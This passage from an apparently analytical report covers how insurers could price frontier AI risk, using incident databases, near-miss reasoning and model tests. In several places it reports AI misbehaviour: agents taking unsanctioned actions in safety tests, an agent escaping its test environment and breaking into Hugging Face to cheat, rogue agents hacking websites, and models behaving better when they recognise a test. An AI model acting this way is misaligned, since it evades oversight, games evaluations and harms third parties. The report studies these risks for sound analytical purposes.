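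The uncertainty can also increase the capital an insurer needs. Suppose its managers want a 99.5% chance of surviving all five years. If they know λ, the chance of a second event is below 0.5% and they can ignore it. If they are unsure of λ, the chance is above 0.5%, and they need another $3 billion of capital to cover a second event. At an 8% cost of capital, this adds about $24,000 a year to the price of each policy. One-year policies avoid much of this cost, since the insurer can raise its price or stop selling after the first event.

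Uncertainty about the size of an event raises the premium more than uncertainty about its frequency, even over one year. If an event is equally likely to hit 10% or 50% of the policies, its average cost is still $3 billion. But with λ at 1.7%, the larger event has a 0.85% chance of happening this year, so the 1-in-200-year loss rises to $5.1 billion. The premium rises from $38,700 to about $54,700, although the expected loss doesn't change.

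### What insurers charge when experts disagree

Insurance professionals charge more for disputed probabilities even where this theory gives them no reason to. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys in which actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers priced hypothetical risks. In some versions, all experts agreed on the probability of a loss. In others, the best estimate was the same but the experts disagreed widely about it, which economists call ambiguity.

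The table converts the answers into multiples of the expected loss. The best estimate of the probability was 1% for the actuaries and underwriters, and 0.5% for the reinsurers.

| Who priced the risk, and what it was | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Actuaries: computer repairs, independent failures | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Actuaries: computer repairs, all units fail together | 1.2 | 11.1 |
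| Underwriters: leak from an underground storage tank | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Reinsurers: defective batch of products | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The actuaries raised their price most in the case closest to a common-cause event, in which 100,000 insured computers all fail or none do. Such a portfolio amounts to one bet, so the disagreement should not have changed its price. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) notes that the actuaries' prices here were inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

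Uncertainty about the size of the loss raised prices too. For the storage tank, the expected loss was $10,000. Underwriters asked for $17,500 on average when they knew both the probability and the size of the loss, $24,400 when only the size was uncertain, $27,000 when only the probability was, and $32,300 when both were.

Actuaries' comments on their questionnaires suggest how they arrived at such prices. Many multiplied the expected loss by a rule-of-thumb factor. One used 1.25 and labelled it "Conf factor". The underwriter who receives this figure may add another margin for the same uncertainty, without knowing that the actuary has already added one. Two margins of 25% would raise the price by 56%. Managers also have personal reasons for caution, because an insolvency could end their careers, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

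These surveys are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the computer question, 9% of the reinsurers replied, and nobody had money at stake. But all three professions reacted to ambiguity in the same direction.

Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurers. The reinsurers would probably sell cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact. An insurer of frontier AI has both problems, since experts disagree about λ and a developer may know about weaknesses it has not disclosed.

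### Putting disagreement into the capital rule

Dietz and Walker offer a more systematic alternative to rules of thumb. Their insurer has several models of the risk and does not know which is correct. For each amount of capital, it looks up the highest and lowest probabilities of ruin that any of the models give. With a 1-in-200 standard, it then holds the smallest amount for which

α × highest probability + (1 − α) × lowest probability ≤ 0.5%

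The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. If the models are spread symmetrically around a central one, an insurer with an α of 0.5 is neutral to ambiguity, and one with a higher α dislikes it. The expected loss is still the ordinary average across models, so α affects the premium only through capital.

In the running example, suppose that two equally credible models give values of 0.1% and 0.7% for λ, for an average of 0.4%. Two insurers agree about this evidence but use different values of α. The insurer with α at 0.5 calculates the chance of an event as 0.4%, ignores events when setting its capital, and charges about $11,400. The insurer with α at 0.8 calculates the chance as 0.58%, holds capital for a full event, and charges about $35,000.

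If the models' estimates had instead been 0.4% and 3.0%, averaging 1.7%, both insurers would have held capital for an event and charged about $38,700. An insurer's dislike of ambiguity about frequency has little effect on the premium here unless it changes which disasters the insurer holds capital for.

*Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) applies the rule to hurricane damage to about 5 million Florida homes. Several insurers there failed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, mainly because they had based their prices on two unusually quiet decades. The paper uses 15 models of hurricane activity and assumes that insurers must hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, with a 10% cost of capital. With α at 0.5, the premium is $11.3 billion, of which $3.8 billion is expected loss and $7.5 billion pays for capital. With α at 1, the premium rises by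 20% to $13.6 billion.

They also price cover for 3,000 homes in Dominica, where the disagreement is about how well the buildings would withstand a storm. There, the same change in α raises the premium by 43%, mostly because one set of assumptions gives much higher losses than the others.

Insurers often average their models instead. In the Florida example, averaging the probability that each model assigns to each loss gives a lower premium than 12 of the 15 models do individually. An insurer that does this may think it has allowed for disagreement among the models, even though it has charged less than an ambiguity-neutral insurer would.

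Neither approach helps if the true danger is worse than every model on the list. Dietz and Niehörster accept that an insurer with this worry might reasonably add a rough multiplier. The worry is more serious for frontier AI than for hurricanes, because hurricane modellers can check their work against many past storms.

### Losses without a limit

Every loss considered so far has been finite because the policies have limits. Even if all 10,000 policyholders claimed, the insurer would owe $10 billion. The harm to society has no such limit, and it may be impossible to price even in principle.

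Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a result that economists call the dismal theorem. We can learn little from experience about disasters more extreme than any yet seen. A forecast that allows for this ignorance has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of ever larger losses falls more slowly than exponentially. An extra dollar is also worth more to people the poorer they are, and in the worst scenarios its value can rise so quickly that the small probabilities do not offset it. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, and by a cost-benefit calculation, almost any sacrifice today to protect against the disaster would be worthwhile.

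Weitzman made the answer finite instead of proposing such a sacrifice. He put a very large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and accepted that the policy advice would then depend heavily on that value. In his reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet.

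Doubt about λ alone does not meet them in the running example, because the gamma distribution has a thin tail. Doubt about the size of an event could. Suppose that, once an event has happened, the chance that it costs more than x is $1 billion ÷ x, for any x above $1 billion. If payers are liable only up to a limit M, the expected cost of the event is

$1 billion × (1 + ln(M ÷ $1 billion))

The expected payout is $3.3 billion with a limit of $10 billion, and $7.9 billion with a limit of $1 trillion. Without a limit it is infinite, even before considering how much more a dollar is worth to people in a disaster. An insurer with $10 billion of total limits can therefore still set a sensible premium.

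### Why the market-implied probability is higher than the actual one

Ignoring interest, investors who wanted no reward for bearing risk would pay 1.7 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event with a 1.7% probability occurs. Reading a price this way gives the market-implied probability. It usually exceeds the actual probability, because investors care about what else happens to their wealth when the event occurs.

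An AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of AI companies, whose shares many investors own. An investor who had also sold protection against it would lose money on both at once, when an extra dollar was worth more than usual. Let p be the actual probability and m the value of an extra dollar after an event, relative to its value in a year without one. Then

market-implied probability = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

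Suppose that AI shares make up 40% of investors' wealth and that an event would halve their price, leaving investors 20% poorer. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ wealth³, so m is 1 ÷ 0.8³, or about 1.95. The market-implied probability is 3.3%, nearly twice the actual 1.7%. If the event did not change investors' wealth, m would be 1 and the two probabilities would be equal.

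Froot and Posner show that investors should want no extra reward for a small risk that is independent of the market. Hurricane risk comes close to meeting those conditions, but AI failure risk does not. Uncertainty about λ can add to the problem, because after an event the unsure insurer triples its estimate, and shareholders who do the same will expect more failures and pay less for AI shares. *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium* (Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer, 2013) finds that this kind of learning can greatly increase the effect of a shock on the value of an extra dollar, if investors prefer to resolve uncertainty early. So uncertainty about λ may raise the price of even one-year, single-event cover, because it lowers what investors' other assets would be worth after the event.

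The fall in AI shares accounts for only part of the gap between price and probability. If investors provided the cover directly and wanted compensation only for that risk, they would charge for ordinary losses plus 3.3% of $3 billion. This comes to $19,900 a policy. The insurer charges $38,700 because it must pay 8% on nearly $3 billion of capital, whether or not its investors could diversify the risk.

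Catastrophe bonds have shown a similar gap. Froot and Posner took a spread of about 4% to be realistic for a bond with a 1% chance of loss, even though most natural disasters are only weakly correlated with the stock market. They blamed reinsurers' concentrated holdings and expected spreads to fall as other investors competed. They doubted that investors were simply correcting for models that underestimated the risk, since those models used historical data and sophisticated simulations. Investors in AI risk have no comparable models, so they have more reason to add a margin for error.

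The capital rule alone can greatly change the market-implied probability. At a premium of $38,700, someone who subtracted the $10,000 for ordinary losses and treated the rest as expected loss would infer a λ of 9.6%, although the insurer's estimate is 1.7%. If the insurer's estimate were 0.4%, the same calculation would give about 0.5% under the percentile rule and 6.8% under the tail-average rule.

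## What the incident record can and cannot show

So far, the unsure insurer has used only the fact that no catastrophe happened in four years. Public databases also hold thousands of reports of smaller AI failures, which the insurance industry already cites as evidence of growing risk. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) cites the broker WTW's estimate that incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Before using such numbers to estimate λ, an insurer needs to know what each entry represents and how many failures go unrecorded.

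### What one entry stands for

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who submit news articles and occasionally court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Human editors then group reports of the same event into one incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by 2026, and that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The AIID's definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near harms, so an entry does not show that anyone lost money.

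The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, over six times as many incidents as the AIID. Part of the difference is due to duplication, because the software processes articles in four-day windows and may record a follow-up article a week later as a new incident. Some entries describe no particular event. One, OECD's *AI and Blockchain in Finance* (2026), summarises experts' warnings about what the two technologies might do to financial markets.

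Other researchers track lawsuits. Trout and colleagues took 415 entries from a George Washington University database, removed four that repeated a dispute already listed, and kept the 173 cases from 2023 to 2025 that involved frontier or generative AI. Because they merged only entries about the same dispute, ten customers who sued separately over one defect would appear as ten cases. Lawsuits and news reports also show different risks. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that misinformation dominates the incidents, while intellectual property dominates the litigation.

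*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a registry of agent failures, merges duplicates most carefully. It collected 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. An attack campaign gets one record however many victims it has. But the discovery of a flaw and a later attack that exploits it can get separate records, and an insurer counting causes would want only one.

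None of these collections counts causes. The AIID has a category of "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events with causes, harms and system characteristics similar to those of an earlier incident. Similar causes are not enough to establish a common-cause event, since two chatbots can invent refund policies for unrelated reasons. An insurer would want to know which underlying model was involved, but researchers often leave this out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the provider and deployer of each AI system, but not to the supplier of a general-purpose model inside it. The study didn't need that link to examine whether companies had disclosed such risks to investors. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, leaves out the provider and deployer too, and cautions against treating its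 counts as counts of distinct failures.

### A rising count can fit a falling rate

The number of entries in a database is the product of three quantities:

reports = failures per unit of use × amount of use × chance that a failure reaches the database

An observer who sees only the number of reported incidents can't tell why it changed. If reports double, AI may be failing more often per use, people may be using it more, or journalists may be paying more attention.

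Mengesha and colleagues break the chance that a failure reaches the database into six steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and pass that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If 70% of failures passed each step, 12% would reach the database. If 80% did, 26% would reach it, and the count would more than double without any change in the failures.

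Insurers' claims data have the same problem, because insurers often record AI losses under other categories. Confirmed claims would not yet place AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to IT-Online's account of a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial.

Incident databases are most likely to include failures that are sudden, dramatic and easy to blame on AI, and whose victims speak English and complain publicly. They rarely include slow and diffuse harm. This bias complicates estimates of λ, because subtle errors in a widely shared model would be among the failures least likely to appear.

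In a 2026 study, Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four incident and litigation databases. He estimated that reports grow by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Reports double every 2.7 years at the lowest rate and every 1.4 years at the highest. Eling warns against reading these figures as actuarial loss estimates because they also reflect reporting patterns, wider adoption and changes in what the databases cover.

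Averaging several databases would not remove these influences, since most draw on the same news coverage. For example, the MIT tracker relabels incidents from the AIID, according to Kumar and colleagues, so the two are hardly independent.

Comparisons within a database can also mislead. In the OECD data, Eling found that the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. It would be risky for an underwriter to base a supervision discount on this difference, because the data cover only systems that already have an entry, and accidents that a supervisor prevents usually go unrecorded.

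Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which reports rose while the rate probably fell. They studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support over such thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AIID, and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

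They then estimated the totals from user numbers and OpenAI's published figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate per conversation nearly halved. The estimates are rough because they assume other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability to their reading that use rose while the rate of harm fell, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the trends are too uncertain to classify.

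Entries also vary widely in how much harm they represent. The 12 AIID entries for 2025 corresponded to between 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations, because a few summarised whole populations of users.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent measure for frontier AI from public data for 2023 to 2025, using an index of incidents and an index of usage.

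The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI and disclosures by Anthropic. The disclosures cover matters such as banned accounts, content moderation and reports to a child-protection centre. The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer measures. Before averaging, Trout and colleagues scaled each series so that its 2023 value was 1, although several had little or no data for that year.

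By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level.

Trout and colleagues checked whether the decline depended on their choice of series. Leaving out any one series gives a 2025 ratio between 11% and 31% of the 2023 level. Leaving out two still gives a decline in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception leaves out the AIID and the lawsuits. The incident index then contains only company disclosures, and it rises to 146 because those disclosures barely existed in 2023.

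These checks cannot detect an error that affects all the incident series, such as a change in the chance that an incident is reported. Trout and colleagues expect media attention to inflate the AIID count as AI becomes more prominent, and under-reporting to grow as failures become routine. They suspect that under-reporting has a much larger effect. The table shows what the fall in their ratio would mean under different assumptions.

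| Change in the chance of a report, 2023 to 2025 | Implied change in failures per unit of use |
|---|---|
| Doubled | down 90% |
| Unchanged | down 80% |
| Fell by half | down 61% |
| Fell by 80% | almost none |
| Fell by 90% | nearly doubled |

Other biases may instead cause the incident index to overstate the growth in actual failures. Companies that look harder for misuse find more of it, and their disclosures include harms they prevented.

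The size of the decline also depends on how one measures use. AIID incidents roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. In the only comparison within a single company, the decline was 12%. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is growing much faster than incidents, and they accept that three yearly observations cannot establish a statistical trend.

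Even a perfect version of this index would mainly help to price ordinary losses. λ counts causes, and sending ten times as many messages to the same model does not mean it has ten times as many hidden defects. Heavier use mostly increases the number of customers each defect can affect.

Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies took the 80% fall at face value and cut its estimate of the yearly chance of an ordinary claim from 1% to 0.2%. Its expected ordinary losses would fall from $100 million to $20 million. But its premium would fall only from $38,700 to about $30,700 a policy, because it would still need nearly $3 billion of capital in case of a common-cause event.

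### Counting the 2026 agent incidents

Press coverage of the 2026 break-ins concentrates on what the agents did, but an insurer counting events needs to know why they did it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, for example, describes rogue agents that hacked websites and another agent that submitted false tips about unsolved murders.

Suppose four developers each disclose one break-in during the four-year record. Each agent may have gone wrong for its own reason, or the same outside evaluator may have been testing all four and given them access to real systems through a single configuration mistake. A simple way to tell is to ask whether one repair would have prevented all four break-ins.

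The next table uses the unsure insurer's prior and the premium calculation from the previous section. It initially assumes that every counted event is a $3 billion common-cause event.

| How the insurer counts the four break-ins | Events | Estimate of λ | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate causes | 4 | 15.5% | $76,800 |
| One cause behind three, another behind the fourth | 2 | 8.6% | $57,700 |
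| One cause behind all four | 1 | 5.2% | $48,400 |
| None was a catastrophe | 0 | 1.7% | $38,700 |

An insurer that had read the evidence and still gave equal weight to four causes and one cause would average the two estimates to get 10.3%.

Merging the break-ins lowers the estimate of λ but can raise the estimated size of each event, as with the six reports in the earlier example. If a cause that reaches four developers would hit 60% of policyholders instead of 30%, an event would cost $6 billion, and the premium with λ at 5.2% would be about $86,700. This is more than the insurer would charge if it treated the break-ins as four separate events of the original size.

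The last row is the right one for λ unless many customers' deployments failed together. A break-in during a test can be serious for the victim without being a catastrophe for the insurer. Counting each break-in as a full common-cause event would double the premium, even though the losses were far below $3 billion.

The insurer's customers could share a risk even if a configuration mistake were confirmed. Most businesses never use the evaluator, so its mistake could not affect them. But if agents from four developers all exploited the same opening, their models may share a tendency to exploit such openings, which would expose the customers who rent them. The insurer should record the mistake and the agents' response to it separately, because repairing the test environment corrects only the mistake.

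### Can near misses reveal the catastrophe rate?

A break-in that causes little damage may still be informative as a near miss. In principle, an insurer can split λ into two parts:

λ = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

This is attractive because near misses are more common than catastrophes, so their rate is easier to estimate. The difficulty is the second part.

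Suppose the record contains 100 near misses in four years, or 25 a year, and none became a catastrophe. By the same reasoning as for clean years, the 95% upper bound on the chance of escalation is about 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. Multiplying 25 by 3% gives an upper bound on λ of 0.75 a year, the same as the bound from four clean years alone. With 1,000 near misses in those four years, the yearly rate would be ten times as high and the bound on escalation a tenth as large, so the bound on λ would still be 0.75. Near misses can improve the estimate only if the insurer has separate evidence about the chance of escalation.

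Engineers can sometimes supply that evidence by examining the safeguards that remained after the near miss. If three independent safeguards remained, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of escalation was 0.1%. With 25 near misses a year, λ would be 0.025 a year. But if whatever defeats one safeguard usually weakens the others, the second might have a 50% chance of failing once the first has failed, and the third a 50% chance once both have failed. The chance of escalation would then be 2.5%, and λ would be 0.63 a year.

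This calculation works better for a nuclear plant than for an AI agent, because engineers can test a plant's pumps and valves separately. An agent's safeguards may include a second model from the same provider that checks the first one's work, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often both would make the same mistake. For AI agents, the near-miss count mainly helps engineers decide which safeguards to examine.

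Aviation incident reports are less useful for estimating frequencies than aviation's reputation suggests. Mengesha and colleagues credit incident monitoring with safety improvements in both aviation and nuclear power, but a report can lead to an improvement even if no one knows how common the problem is. NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system merges multiple reports of the same incident, as Kumar and colleagues do with agents. NASA states that its reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

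The public record of AI near misses is even thinner. Kumar and colleagues distinguish realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. Of the 92 failures in their registry that involved no attacker, 87 caused realised harm and only five were near misses. Companies probably seldom publish malfunctions that did no damage, since it is hard to believe that 95% of agent malfunctions cause harm.

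Near misses found by security researchers have the opposite problem, because their number depends on how much time researchers spend looking. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the 487 records, but only five of those 285 involved realised harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved realised harm. This share rises to 31% without the largest publisher and to 40% without the ten largest. An insurer could not use any of these percentages as the chance of escalation, because each depends on who was publishing. Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

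### What mandatory reporting would add

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Once its rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers and deployers of those systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers only a handful of frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 2027. Both laws are limited to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI as of May 2026.

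These reporting duties would do little to change the count of catastrophes, because an outage or attack that cost billions would be public knowledge anyway. They also would not lengthen the four-year record. A fifth year without a catastrophe would lower the unsure insurer's estimate only from 1.72% to 1.67%, whether or not reporting was mandatory.

The gain would come mostly from smaller events and better evidence about causes. The American rules should capture some break-ins and losses of control that developers would otherwise keep private. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice went further by requiring developers that signed it to give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root-cause analysis. An investigator could use that information to tell whether four break-ins shared a cause.

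But insurers may never see these reports. Neither state law requires public disclosure, and EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish what they receive. A regulator could know that several developers had reported the same weakness while insurers kept pricing policies as if the incidents were unrelated.

New reporting duties will also distort the trend when they take effect. If the chance that an incident is reported rises from 10% to 80%, the number of reports will rise eightfold even if nothing else changes. Analysts would need to start a new data series at that point. They would still need usage figures from developers to calculate a failure rate, because a complete list of failures does not show how many tasks succeeded.

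Several proposals would give insurers more incident data. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory public disclosure of severe incidents, modelled on American rules for cyberattacks, and a database that insurers build and share. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on aviation's incident reporting system. A voluntary database would make it easier to learn about unfamiliar failures, but insurers still would not know how likely an incident is to be reported.

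Mandatory reporting can produce much more complete data. Since 2017, the US Treasury has required insurers to report terrorism-risk data annually, exempting those that earn less than $10 million from the relevant lines. At least 90% of relevant insurers respond, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). A similar requirement for AI claims could collect the details needed to trace causes, letting the Treasury link claims that no single insurer could connect.

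## What model tests and disaster scenarios add

Insurers of new technologies commonly make up for a missing loss history in two ways. They can test the product, as car insurers do when they pay for crash tests, or describe the disasters they fear and estimate what each would cost. Neither method depends on how many failures the press reports.

### From a test result to a premium

A test measures how often a system fails at a task. To turn that into an expected loss, the insurer needs two more numbers:

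expected loss = failures per task × tasks per year × average loss per failure

Suppose a policyholder's agent handles 50,000 tasks a year and fails at one in 10,000, or five a year. One failure in 500 leads to a $1 million claim and the rest cost nothing, so the average cost per failure is $2,000. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, the same as for ordinary claims in the running example.

Trout and colleagues suggest a source for each number. The failure rate could come from performance evaluations, which give a system tasks like those it will face at work. The cost of similar human mistakes is a guide to the loss per failure. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, shows how bad a failure can get. The number of tasks would ideally come from the model provider's usage records, much as some car insurers collect driving data. A firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise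 documents would then pay less than one that runs many AI customer-service agents, even if their revenues were equal.

Test results also describe the current system rather than the older one that produced past insurance claims. Two firms using the same model can have very different failure rates if one has better safeguards. Insurers in other fields already price such differences. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. *The New Frontier*, by Schneider and Szpruch, also calls for new ways of measuring AI risk, on the grounds that AI systems now plan and act as well as predict.

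Red teaming is less reliable as an upper limit on losses than Trout and colleagues imply. If testers get an agent to leak customer records, the insurer learns that a leak can happen, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not manage it in the time they had.

Establishing a low failure rate also takes a lot of testing. By the same rule as for clean years, an insurer would need about 30,000 test tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. After 100 tasks without a failure, the upper bound is 3%. For the agent above, a 3% rate would mean 1,500 failures a year and an expected loss of $3 million, three times the policy limit.

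### Ten failures in 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards switched off. The observed rate is 8.2%. A standard 95% interval includes every true rate p that satisfies

|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122)

This gives a range of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%.

An insurer that used this range as the failure rate for the agent above would calculate an expected loss of $4.5 million to $14.4 million a year, on a policy that pays at most $1 million. The result is absurd because the test did not measure how often agents misbehave at work. Working agents normally have their safeguards on, and most of their tasks offer no tempting opportunity to exceed their instructions. Even an unsanctioned action may do no damage.

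To estimate how often the agent would take unsanctioned actions in deployment, the insurer would need to know how often ordinary work offers an opening like those in the test, and how often the safeguards fail to stop the agent. If one task in 1,000 offers an opening and the safeguards fail to stop 1% of attempts, the agent would take an unsanctioned action about once in 24 years. If one task in 100 offers an opening and the safeguards fail to stop 10% of attempts, it would take about four a year. The second estimate is 100 times the first, whereas the top of the statistical interval is only about three times the bottom.

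Even that interval may be too narrow, because its calculation assumes the runs are independent. Suppose testers ran about a dozen scenarios ten times each, and results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3. The 122 runs would then contain as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 2.7% and 22%.

### Pricing the job instead of the model

Examining an agent's work directly is one way to narrow the gap between tests and work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent's trace, the log of the tools it used and the messages it sent during a job, with what the customer had at stake. Xu, Dai and colleagues consider a single price per model unfair to customers with little to lose, because deleting a file may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a live system.

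Their software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It scores the action for how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it was, when in the job it occurred, and how clearly the logs could link it to a loss. It then multiplies the weighted total of these scores by an irreversibility score, which is zero if the agent only read something. The score for the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions. A two-parameter curve converts this into a probability of failure, and the customer's assets and policy terms determine the expected claim.

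In one example, an agent corrects how a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database without a trial run. The update raises the estimated probability of failure from 5.9% to about 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium, which includes a charge for extreme losses, is $12,324.

Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one job. Stopping the agent before it touches the live database would make more sense, and the software would do this if the customer set the alert threshold at 15%. But the exact probabilities deserve little weight, because they come from a default curve that assigns a 4.7% chance of failure even to a trace with no risky actions.

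Xu and colleagues then simulated 25,000 jobs. A single price per model differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. A real insurer should expect a smaller improvement, because the simulation generated the traces from the same hidden failure probabilities that determined the losses. On 5,000 real coding traces, the score only modestly predicted which tasks had failed. It would rank a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time.

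The method looks more useful for deciding which jobs a human should check. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing the 19% of jobs where a review would help most reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A simpler rule that flagged every dangerous type of tool required more reviews and prevented less loss. However, the losses are estimates based on public incidents, and the study assumes how much of each loss a review would prevent. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but there are no closed insurance claims to check the dollar amounts against.

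Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions. They also acknowledge that it does not remove the risk of many customers failing together. To illustrate that risk, they assume a 1% yearly chance of a shock that costs each customer $50,000 on average. The last column below multiplies their expected losses by 100 to show what the shock would cost if it happened.

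| Customers | Expected shock losses per year | Loss if the shock happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 1 million | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 10 million | $5 billion | $500 billion |

The expected loss in the top row is almost the same as in the running example, where common-cause events cost $51 million a year on average. But the shock costs $5 billion instead of $3 billion, so the insurer would need about $2 billion more capital, which would cost another $160 million a year at 8%. The bottom row is far above the low tens of billions of dollars that Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb.

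The 1% does not come from the traces. Xu and colleagues also simulate 0% and 5%, and nothing in their data supports one of these values over the others.

### Can an insurer trust the tests?

Providers replace their models every few months, so an insurer may be covering a model it never had tested. The usual solution is to test again, since a new version can go through the same tasks within days, whereas claims take a year or more to arrive. Xu and colleagues suggest that a major upgrade should trigger a new assessment or a revised premium. This works if the insurer knows about the change. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because users found it too flattering. An insurer that tested every quarter could have missed that version.

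A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. If it recognised half the tests and never misbehaved in those, the true rate of misbehaviour would be twice the measured rate, and if it recognised nine in ten, it would be ten times the measured rate. The best check is to compare test results with traces from ordinary use, since a large gap would show that the tests are unrealistic.

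Tests can also mislead in the other direction, because an agent may do things to pass a test that it would have no reason to do in actual use. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describe how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal information that would help it cheat. An insurer that covers a developer therefore also has to treat such tests as a source of claims.

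Developers have a reason to tune their systems to any test that lowers their premiums. Insurers can respond by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them often. If a system fails at 1% of the published tasks and 4% of the new ones, the insurer should use the 4% rate. The insurer has a stronger incentive to check the test than an auditor who earns the same fee whatever the result, because the insurer pays the claims if the test was too easy.

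### Failures that happen together

Better tests would still not give the insurer λ. Suppose an agent fails at one task in 10,000. The failures might be scattered among different firms on different days, or they might all come from one kind of tax question that every firm will ask in the same week. Testing one agent at a time would show the same failure rate in both cases.

The insurer could learn more by giving the same unusual tasks to many policyholders' agents. If each agent fails 2% of the tasks and the failures are independent, two agents will both fail only 0.04% of them. If they instead both fail 1%, then when one fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too. These results would help the insurer estimate how many policyholders would be affected if such a task arose, but not how often one will arise.

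Trout and colleagues recommend more testing along these lines, including "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the fault spreads. Most red teaming still covers only one agent at a time. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge when many agents interact.

This work deserves attention because the affected share matters more to the premium than either of the other estimates. The table shows what happens in the running example if the insurer halves one number and leaves the rest unchanged.

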